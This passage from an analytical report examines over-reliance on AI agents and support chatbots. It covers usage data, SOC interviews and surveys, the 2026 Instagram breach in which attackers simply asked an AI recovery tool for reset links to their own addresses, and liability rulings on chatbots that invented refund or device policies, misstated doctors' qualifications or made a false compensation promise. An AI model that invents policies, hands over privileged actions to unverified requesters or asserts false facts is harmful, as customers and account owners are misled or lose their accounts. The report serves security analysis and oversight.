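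Willison (2026), a software developer outside Anthropic, comments on these results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not review safely. He is less convinced by Anthropic's claims about how well its automated checks resist prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation.

### How supervision changes with experience

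Experienced Claude Code users give it more freedom than new users do. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. The difference suggests growing trust, but the product required manual approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they had wanted all along. People who dislike working with an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may include more people who trusted it from the start.

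Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures less favorably, stressing that experienced users grant the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

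In 32% of interruptions, users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A rise in such interruptions shows that people are present and involved, but not that they would spot a dangerous action. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations to check its sorting.

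Less supervision can also be justified if the agent fails less, since people then have less to correct. Among Anthropic employees, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But an average success rate is a poor measure of rare, serious mistakes, which approval requests are supposed to catch.

Programmers can often supervise an agent by interrupting it because they can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if something breaks. A support employee watching an agent send a password reset link can't do either, and an impostor would already have the link by the time she stopped the agent.

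### Records from outside programming

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, and at most a few percent were in customer service. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The irreversible share is probably much higher for customer service agents, because messages and refunds are a large part of their work.

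A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Claude judged this from the text surrounding each action, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower. The share was 87% for actions in the simplest tasks and 67% for those in the most complex. Operators may supervise agents least where the work is hardest to check, partly because it is impractical to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

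None of this measures how often support agents make the wrong decision, and an operator's ordinary records may not either. If an agent sends a reset link to an impostor, the system logs a quickly resolved request and a satisfied user. The operator can count the mistake only after it traces a sample of refunds and resets or the account's owner complains.

In a pilot programme this spring, Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies of its usage data. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction, and they usually adapted the model's output instead of using it word for word.

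Adapting an answer is some evidence of attention, but it doesn't show that the user checked the facts. An employee can shorten a paragraph about refunds, make it friendlier and send it to a customer without noticing that the deadline is wrong. The researchers could not look for such cases because they saw only the categories that Claude had assigned, not the conversations.

Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in a single SOC put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting what they were looking at, and 31% of the questions were about understanding a command. They seldom asked the model to make a high-stakes decision, but an explanation can still mislead an analyst who makes the decision herself, as with the incomplete alert summary described earlier.

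### Interviews with security staff

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) at 17 organisations. They were analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses), and all had used language models before. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average.

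Participants listed possible uses of language models on an online whiteboard and rated each one for impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow that included a model and argued against their own design. Near the end, they assessed five risks that the researchers presented, including false statements, leaks of confidential data and over-reliance. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from practical experience or from expectation.

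The interviews produced 15 uses in six groups. The table gives examples from each.

| Group | Examples | Participants' experience or view |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing scripts and detection rules | Most used models to start coding; generated rules sometimes mixed up products |
| Incident detection | Finding unusual activity or phishing | Nobody reported using a model to find unusual activity; one SOC had tried one on over 300 emails its spam filters missed |
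| Incident analysis | Sorting alerts, studying malware, writing search queries | Most wanted assistance with sorting, not automation; search queries worked well in some vendors' tools |
| Incident response | Planning, automatic containment, reports | Reports were a popular use; participants disagreed about automatic action |
| Communication | Summaries for executives | Already in use, with modest benefits |
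| Knowledge | Summarising reports on threats, explaining unfamiliar logs, training staff | Almost all found summaries of threats useful |

Participants preferred tasks in which the model mainly handles text. An analyst can read a draft report before it goes out, and a clumsy sentence does little damage. Participants were much more reluctant to let a model raise alarms or assess incidents. One red teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." Participants also complained that general models lacked information about their organisation. In one SOC, a model repeatedly flagged the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers and it had no information that the company had scheduled them.

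The interviewees disagreed about how much of the response to automate. One analyst considered automatic responses too risky, while another thought acting late was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. In general, managers stressed the need for automation, while analysts stressed the need for manual checks.

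Some of these judgements may be out of date. Participants thought that language models could not reliably decipher deliberately obscured malicious code, but anyone interviewed in early 2025 was describing models several generations older than today's. One engineer was still testing models for incident reports when interviewed, but told the researchers later in the study that the system was in regular use. Models' lack of information about a company's backups will probably last longer, because even a better model won't have it unless someone connects the right data.

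### From false alarms to missed attacks

For years, SOC staff complained mainly about false alarms, which exhaust analysts and waste their time. Thurner and colleagues found more worry about attacks that a language model wrongly dismisses. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", one security chief told them. In almost all interviews, over-reliance received the highest risk rating, above false statements by the model. The researchers had put over-reliance on the list of risks themselves, which may have made it more prominent, though participants had also voiced concerns freely beforehand.

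Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on people and working conditions. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, convincing explanations and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. One manager described how a team might stop reviewing a model's work without deciding to. The model does well, someone skips a review because it is easier, and after enough skipped reviews the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify output.

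Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. This is a problem for the common view that models help junior staff most, and for the onboarding tools that two of the organisations had built. A new analyst who asks a model instead of a senior colleague gets answers faster, but is the least able to tell when one is wrong.

A majority wanted models to raise an alarm when in doubt and leave the final check to a person. This reduces missed attacks at first but can again leave analysts with too many false alarms. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks, and its model passes all 10 to analysts. If it also passes on 2% of the harmless alerts, analysts review about 210 alerts, and roughly one in 21 is real. If the model is more cautious and passes on 20%, they review about 2,000, and only one in 200 is real. Analysts who are tired and rarely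 see a real attack may then miss some of the attacks the model flagged.

### Safeguards that people recommend but do not use

Most participants considered human review an essential countermeasure. Some also proposed having two people approve a change, or having a second model check the first. Many wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources, but one engineer objected that a model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, as happened in several of the experiments on explanations.

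Thurner and colleagues found a wide gap between recommendation and practice:

- Almost all participants suggested retrieval, in which software looks up the organisation's own documents and gives them to the model with the question. One reported using it.
- Several proposed fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a SOC's own data. Nobody had done it, and some said they lacked the data or expertise.
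- Almost all regarded running models on the organisation's own computers as an easy way to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC.
- Participants recommended internal rules on AI use. One security chief said that employees forwarded company data to private email accounts so that they could put it into ChatGPT.

Human review was the main safeguard participants said they already used, but their accounts are weaker evidence for it than for the other safeguards. People may overstate how thoroughly they check, as the researchers acknowledge, and interviews cannot show how many errors the checks catch. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study also reviewed every command, in the sense that each one appeared on their screen and required an answer.

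Participants wanted to adopt language models despite these concerns. They expected competitors to gain an advantage and attackers to use the same technology, and one engineer said there was "no turning back now" for his employer. An organisation under this kind of pressure may introduce a model before the safeguards its own staff recommend are ready. In that case, its use of the model shows little about whether the staff trust it.

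The study is a good source for the kinds of problem that SOC staff encounter, but not for how common each one is. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, LinkedIn and recommendations, and advertised the subject, which probably attracted people interested in language models. They also turned away three volunteers who had never used one. Most participants were in Western Europe. The paper's reviewers were also concerned that the paper marks a use as based on experience even if only one participant had tried it and the others were imagining it.

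### Surveys of customers and developers

Surveys cover far more people than interviews, but their questions are simpler. Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Yet in Gartner's 2026 survey, customers with a service problem often chose to use a third-party AI tool. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind. People may well dislike a company's chatbot because it makes staff harder to reach, but readily believe another chatbot's answers about the company.

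The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and that an estimated 37% of the population had interacted with one in 2022. Many of these systems followed fixed rules or recognised keywords, and only some used language models. The agency drew on complaints from customers who had received useless answers or got stuck in repetitive exchanges without reaching a person. It warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction.

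Complaints come from people with a grievance, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail. Over-trust is also under-reported in them. A customer stuck in a loop knows something has gone wrong, but one who accepts a fluent, false answer about a fee has no reason to complain until the fee appears on her statement. Language models have probably reduced loops more than false answers, because they understand questions better than the keyword systems of 2023 did but can also invent answers.

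Use and distrust of AI tools are both widespread among programmers. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. When asked about the accuracy of the output, 46% said they distrusted it and 33% said they trusted it. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 30% would have distrusted the output while using the tools or planning to. Stack Overflow sells services to companies. It also recruits many respondents through its own site, and programmers who still go there for answers may be less satisfied with AI than those who have stopped visiting.

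### Distrust alongside reliance

It is often sensible to use a tool without trusting it. A programmer who expects errors can run the code, read it and keep the parts that work. Her distrust would be a problem for her employer only if it didn't affect what she checks, and a survey question about accuracy in general does not measure whether it does.

People's general opinions of AI may have little influence on a particular decision. Someone can believe that AI often makes mistakes and still find nothing wrong with a paragraph they are reading. The randomised trial of warnings described earlier is consistent with this. The interviews suggest that the same thing can happen more gradually. SOC staff rated over-reliance as the greatest danger, but some of them skipped checks when they were busy.

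The sceptics and the people who over-rely may also be different people. If half of a company's employees distrust the assistant and check everything, while the other half trust it and check nothing, 50% will report distrust in a survey and the usage records will still show many unchecked answers. To distinguish this from a workforce in which even the doubters don't check, the company would have to link each employee's survey responses to their usage records, which few employees would welcome.

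Customers often have less choice than employees. If a bank offers only a chatbot at night, a customer who needs to know that night whether her card will work abroad may have to act on the chatbot's answer even if she doesn't trust it. She would count as a sceptic in a survey, but if the answer is wrong, she will still be unable to withdraw money abroad.

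## The Instagram account-recovery breach of 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool for people who could not log in. The tool sent password reset links to the attackers' own email addresses when they asked it to.

### What Meta told the authorities

Meta, which owns Instagram, described the breach in letters to state attorneys general, who receive companies' reports of such incidents in many US states. The main source is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general.

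The tool, High Touch Support, helped users who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. During the conversation, a user could ask for a password reset link by email. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user supplied differed from the one registered for the account. Because of a bug, it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account. Meta says the bug was in "a separate code path" and that the tool itself "functioned as intended".

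Anyone who received such a link could set a new password. According to Meta, they could then log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Another 37 were in Nebraska. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners, and SecurityWeek, a trade news site, applies the same caveat to the total. The number of people affected by the breach could still be higher than 20,225, because the total leaves out owners with two-factor authentication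 whose passwords were changed and assumes that Meta identified every improper reset.

The Maine entry dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. An intruder could have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, and reached other accounts linked to the Instagram profile. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what information, if any, intruders had viewed.

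On the day of the discovery, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had sent through the faulty path. It then required the owners of affected accounts to pass a security check before logging in, and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the address comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. According to the Maine entry, Meta did not offer victims identity theft protection.

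### The launch in March

In December, Meta announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), where it admitted that its support had not always met expectations. On 19 March, Meta (2026) began to offer the assistant worldwide as "a solution — not just a suggestion". Meta listed resetting passwords among the actions the assistant could take. These actions were available immediately on Facebook and were to follow on Instagram.

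Meta also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. This was the riskier part of the launch because these users, unlike those already logged in, had not given the company evidence of their identity.

In the same announcement, Meta claimed that AI could prevent account takeovers by noticing suspicious combinations of events, such as a login from a new place followed by a password change. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* later contrasted this claim with the breach. The contrast is a little unfair, because Meta was describing early tests of separate systems for enforcing its rules, not the support assistant. Meta has not said whether those systems were monitoring the hijacked accounts.

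Meta also promised that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions. Its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It did not mention account recovery, although a mistake there can give a stranger full control of the account.

Any judgement of the tool should count the honest users it helped, but Meta has not published that number. In December it reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 50% to 65%. This figure does not measure what High Touch Support achieved on Instagram, because Meta had made several changes by then, including better alerts and better recognition of familiar devices, and had only begun to test the assistant on Facebook.

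### What journalists added

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* made the breach public on 1 June. Intruders took over several accounts around that time, including those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, a senior US Space Force official and the Obama White House, the last of which had not posted since 2017. They posted pro-Iranian messages on the two government-related accounts. Meta disputes that the White House account was taken over by this method, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers during AI chatbot* (2026).

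Other intruders wanted short usernames, such as common first names, which sell for high prices. Thieves had stolen these for years, usually by deceiving the owner, taking over a phone number or bribing someone at a telephone company, but in this case they only had to ask the chatbot. TechCrunch also reports that no Meta employee or contractor took part in the chats.

Hackers published a video of a takeover in which the system sent a one-time code to an address the requester had just supplied, then allowed the password reset. TechCrunch confirmed that the inbox in the video had received the code, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*. The code proved only that the requester could read messages at that address, although the step looked like authentication.

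*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article, cites internal Meta documents showing that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. Intruders got into 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 accounts presumably belong to the people in the Maine filing. The article does not explain what happened to the other 14,000. Someone may have reset the passwords on those accounts but been unable to log in, which would fit Meta's statement about two-factor authentication.

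### Whether two-factor authentication worked

Several early reports contradict that statement. The Decoder wrote that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) attributed a similar claim to security researchers. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* reported on 3 June that Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said someone had hacked a secondary account that had two-factor authentication.

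The hackers supported Meta's version. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported on 1 June that the people who released the video said their method had failed against every account with this protection. This is good evidence because they were advertising the method and had no obvious reason to understate how well it worked. They also said it four days before Meta wrote to Nebraska.

Part of the conflict may come from what people meant by "hacked". If the system reset a password without checking for two-factor authentication, the owner's old password would stop working, and she could reasonably conclude that someone had taken her account even if the intruder never got in. That would not explain Wong's case if the intruder did log in, but the intruder could have used another method. The evidence suggests that two-factor authentication generally stopped this attack, but it does not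 rule out exceptions. Meta's count would miss any exceptions because it includes only users without two-factor authentication.

### When the abuse began and when Meta stopped it

Hackers may have known about the weakness before 17 April. The Decoder, relying on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, dates the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March, within days of the launch. Engadget attributes a similar statement to 404 Media. In the text of the New York Times report, Isaac and Tan say that hackers discovered the bug in May, but a photo caption gives March, as does the summary in GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*.

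The Maine entry gives 17 April as the start of the breach, which would rule out May. A March start is possible, but people can discuss a weakness for weeks before anyone uses it. KrebsOnSecurity reports that word spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, so a small group may have used the method before it became widely known. If attackers were resetting passwords in March, Meta's total may leave out those victims.

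Sources also differ on when Meta responded. Meta told Nebraska that it discovered the abuse and disabled the tool on Sunday 31 May. The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May, while KrebsOnSecurity says only that Meta issued one over the weekend. Both rely on The CyberSec Guru, so they are not independent confirmation. On Monday 1 June, Koebler (2026) wrote in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety" allegedly linked to* that hackers' channels had reported the method failing within the previous 24 hours. This fits Meta's date better than The Decoder's.

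Reports of takeovers continued after Meta announced on Monday that it had fixed the problem. On Tuesday, TechCrunch found more users complaining of lost accounts and members of a Telegram channel claiming that the method still worked. According to Android Authority, some members said Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the function behind it accessible. The people making these claims were also selling stolen usernames, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

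The complaints do not prove that the weakness remained. An owner who seldom opens Instagram might discover on Tuesday that someone had taken her account on Saturday. Meta was also sending victims password reset emails, which anyone who had just read about the earlier attacks could mistake for new ones. TechCrunch cautions that it is hard to tell whether all the accounts were taken over by the same method. The CyberSec Guru described a further weakness in Facebook's recovery process, which Meta does not mention in its letter to Nebraska.

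### Prompt injection, a confused deputy or an ordinary bug

In Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, security experts describe the attack as prompt injection, and The Decoder uses the same term. But a stranger who says "this is my account" is lying about a fact, not overriding the operator's instructions. The request that 404 Media published was short and polite, and it contained no instruction for the model to disregard its instructions.

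Willison (2026) made the same objection in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, writing that the case "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection" (evidently meaning prompt injection). In his view, Meta's mistake was to connect a support bot to the recovery process in a way that let someone take over an account in one conversation. His view fits the published request well. It would be wrong only if Meta had instructed the model to refuse unregistered addresses and the attackers' messages had overridden that instruction. Meta has not published the model's instructions.

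The distinction affects what a company should fix. A model that better resists prompt injection would have prevented many of the takeovers if injection was the cause, but it would have made little difference if the model was working as intended when it passed on an ordinary request.

The CyberSec Guru calls the breach a confused deputy attack, which fits because the system used its privileges for people who did not own the accounts. An ordinary "forgot password" page also sends reset emails at the request of people who have not logged in, but it is safe because the emails go only to the registered address. Instagram's system became dangerous when it let the requester choose the address.

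The confused deputy may have been other software rather than the language model. If the model only passed the address to software that sent the link without comparing addresses, then that software misused its privileges. The term "confused deputy" describes what went wrong but does not explain why the check was missing. An executive at the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had received "privileged actions without privileged access controls", which does not explain it either.

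Meta spokesman Andy Stone told The New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not to blame. If the system never compared the addresses, that would explain why such a plain request worked on so many accounts. If the attackers had needed to persuade the model, it would probably have refused some requests and granted others depending on the wording. Programmers could have made the same mistake in a web form that didn't use AI.

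Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) accepts this explanation and adds that the chatbot was not independently deciding to hand over accounts. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because nobody outside Meta has shown what the model was supposed to decide. The phrase "functioned as intended" is reassuring only if the intended design was sound. Engineers may have written a check that failed in this part of the code, or they may have built the recovery function without one because each team assumed that another component, perhaps the model, would verify who was asking. Meta could describe either case as a bug in a separate code path.

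Meta had a commercial reason to protect its AI's reputation. Isaac and Tan report that in early June it introduced an agent that other businesses can use for customer service. But Meta also had reason to be accurate, since misleading an attorney general risks legal trouble. Its statement that it will "fix the authentication check" suggests that a check existed, or at least that its engineers thought the check should be done in code. On the public evidence, a bug is the most likely cause and prompt injection the least likely. A bug is also compatible with the confused deputy description.

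### In what sense this was over-trust

Meta trusted the whole recovery workflow (the chat assistant, the reset function and the checks between them) to act for locked-out users without an employee's approval, and the workflow was not reliable enough for that. If the bug explanation is right, Meta did not necessarily over-trust the model's judgement, because it may never have used the model to decide who owned an account.

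This broader use of the term needs limits, or every software bug would count as over-trust. The stronger reason to use it here is that Meta took so long to notice the problem. By Meta's dates, strangers entered an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, although a large share of the takeovers may have come in the last few days. Meta said the system should have rejected every request that named an unregistered address, so it should have sent no links to such addresses. A daily count of those links would have revealed the problem as soon as the first one went out. Meta either did not keep such a count or did not act on it.

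The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argues that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity. This is plausible but unproven. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity that impostors also talk human support staff into giving away accounts. If an employee had typed the new address into the same faulty system, the system would presumably still have sent the link. But an employee handles far fewer requests than an assistant that usually replies within five seconds, and might have become suspicious after seeing ten unfamiliar addresses in one day.

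this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* points out that the breach came soon after Meta had laid off thousands of employees, but does not establish a connection. An outsider cannot tell whether more staff would have caught the error without knowing who reviewed the code and what tests they ran.

Meta's internal records could show how much it relied on the model. The table lists the most useful ones.

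| Record | Sign that Meta relied on the model's judgement | Sign that Meta relied on a check in code |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | They told the model to decide whether the requester owned the account | They told the model to pass requests to the recovery system |
| Design documents for the reset function | They allowed any address the model supplied | They allowed only the registered address |
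| History of the code | It contains no comparison of addresses | It contains a comparison that failed or did not run |
| Logs of conversations | The model refused some requests for unregistered addresses and granted others | The model passed on every such request, whatever the wording |

The records might also show that the design documents required a comparison of addresses and that the model's instructions told it to judge ownership. In that case Meta would have planned two safeguards, and both would have failed. Pre-launch test results would show whether anyone had tried an unregistered address. If nobody had, Meta relied on an untested check. If someone had and the system accepted the address, Meta launched the tool despite a known fault.

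### After the breach

Meta kept its wider plans for AI support. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to leave all products running and pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". The experiment was probably all or part of the tool that Meta told Nebraska it had disabled, although the names differ.

It is unclear whether the Instagram recovery tool has returned. On 21 September, Meta still advertised an assistant that could reset passwords securely and help people regain access to their accounts, "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram". The product page also offered help to logged-out users in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Much of this text repeats the March announcement, so it may be outdated. Meta does not mention the breach on the page or say whether it has repaired the check.

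The legal consequences seem to have been modest. ClassActionU, a website that recruits people for group lawsuits, invited victims to join a possible case against Meta. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit over the breach or of a regulator doing more than receiving Meta's notices.

Victims learned of the breach in stages. Meta was sending some of them security warnings in the first days of June, according to TechCrunch. The Maine entry lists 19 June as the consumer notification date. That is two weeks after Meta's letters to the states, so it was presumably the planned date for formal notices.

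People who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they could not reach a human being about the problem. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that Meta's manual review of a disputed account takes days, while a thief can resell a username much sooner. Wong told Reuters that reinstating an account took only 5 to 10 minutes, but Wong is a former Meta employee with a public following and may not be a typical customer. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta lists the security check and the password resets among its remedies, but no way for victims to reach an employee.

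## Other incidents: invented policies, wrong internal advice and excessive permissions

The owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts had not relied on anything the chatbot wrote. In other incidents, customers or employees acted on a wrong answer, and people often argued afterwards about who should have checked it.

### Customers who relied on a company's chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that people could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada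 employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point.

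Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also noted that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

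Air Canada also cited its contract terms but did not submit them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could protect a company. He awarded the difference between the 1,630.36 Canadian dollars Moffatt had paid and the 979.48 dollars the flights should have cost. With interest and fees, the total came to 812.02 dollars.

Moffatt overrelied on the chatbot in the sense that its answer was wrong, but Rivers found the reliance reasonable because a customer can't know which part of a website is accurate. His decision moves the loss to the company, which can check the chatbot's answers against its own rules. But the company has little financial reason to do so if few customers make a claim. If 1,000 customers each overpaid $650 because of the same wrong answer and 10 of them won a refund, the airline would repay $6,500 and keep $643,500.

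The error may not have come from a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Mondaq's *A word of caution* suggests that it may have been a rule-based system with an inaccurate or outdated script. This is plausible because Moffatt booked the first flight about three weeks before ChatGPT was released. The decision is therefore better evidence about legal responsibility than about how often language models invent rules.

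A language model invented a rule at Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features. In April 2025, Cursor users found that they were logged out when they switched between computers. Some wrote to customer support and received an email, signed "Sam", which falsely said that a subscription covered only one device. Users discussed the email on public forums, and some announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and explained that an AI support bot had written the reply.

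The invented policy harmed the company as well as its customers. Customers had good reason to believe it because it matched what they saw on their screens. Cursor had no step for checking statements about its policies against the actual policies before the email went out. Users discovered the mistake quickly because many of them had the same problem and compared their answers in public. A customer with an unusual question about a refund would have had nobody to compare answers with.

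### Later rulings on who is responsible

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany decided a similar case about a chatbot that was clearly an AI system. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In reply to a question on the company's website, the chatbot said that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and offered an appointment. Neither has that qualification. In two other answers, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

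According to Aesthetify, the chatbot's developer had given it only the company's own texts to work from, and these contained no false claims about the two doctors. The consumer association did not accept this account, and the court did not need to settle it. If it is true, the chatbot invented an answer to a very obvious question despite having been given correct documents. Most of the security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues recommended supplying such documents as a safeguard.

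Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers did not express any human decision. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. The court took the company's changes to the chatbot after the complaint as proof of that influence. Aesthetify had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and had added a deterministic filter that removes the word from its answers. The filter does not stop the chatbot from exaggerating a doctor's qualifications in other words.

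Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The court rejected this and found that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they see machines as less fallible than people. The judges cited no study for this, and the experimental evidence is mixed. They added that a company whose customers distrusted AI would hardly have put a chatbot on its website. That is a fair argument against Aesthetify, but it is better evidence of what the company expected than of what customers do.

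The court prohibited the false claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The association did not have to show that any patient had booked a treatment because of the claims. The court did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling is not final because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

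*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots write on their websites, meaning liable even if they took care. Moffatt's case was formally about negligence, but Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had tested or maintained the chatbot before concluding that the company had not taken reasonable care. The wrong answer was therefore nearly enough to make the airline liable. Two rulings, one from a small claims tribunal and the other open to appeal, are still weak evidence of a trend.

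A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025, finding the provider of a general-purpose chatbot not liable. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes the case. Mr. Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot responded that its information was correct, wrote that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

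The Hangzhou court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because the chatbot was not its agent and Liang could not reasonably treat the generated text as a commitment. It also found that the provider had taken enough care by displaying prominent warnings and using the usual techniques for improving accuracy, and that Liang had suffered no actual harm. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, the court noted that the false information had not affected his later decisions.

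The Chinese ruling does not directly contradict the other two, even apart from the differences between the legal systems. An airline can anticipate questions about its fares and knows the answers. A provider whose chatbot answers questions about everything can't check every answer in advance, and the Hangzhou court gave this as a reason for not requiring accuracy. Many customers now take their service problems to an outside chatbot. If a general-purpose chatbot misstates an airline's refund rule, the airline did not write the answer, and on the Hangzhou court's reasoning the provider may not owe the customer anything.

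DLA Piper knew of no comparable decision in the United States as of June 2026. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, already bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the injured person was partly at fault, so a customer's failure to check an answer could still matter.

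### Wrong advice on an internal forum at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta was involved in an incident that exposed company and user data to employees not allowed to see it. The technology news site The Information reported it first. The fullest account with a statement from Meta is The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

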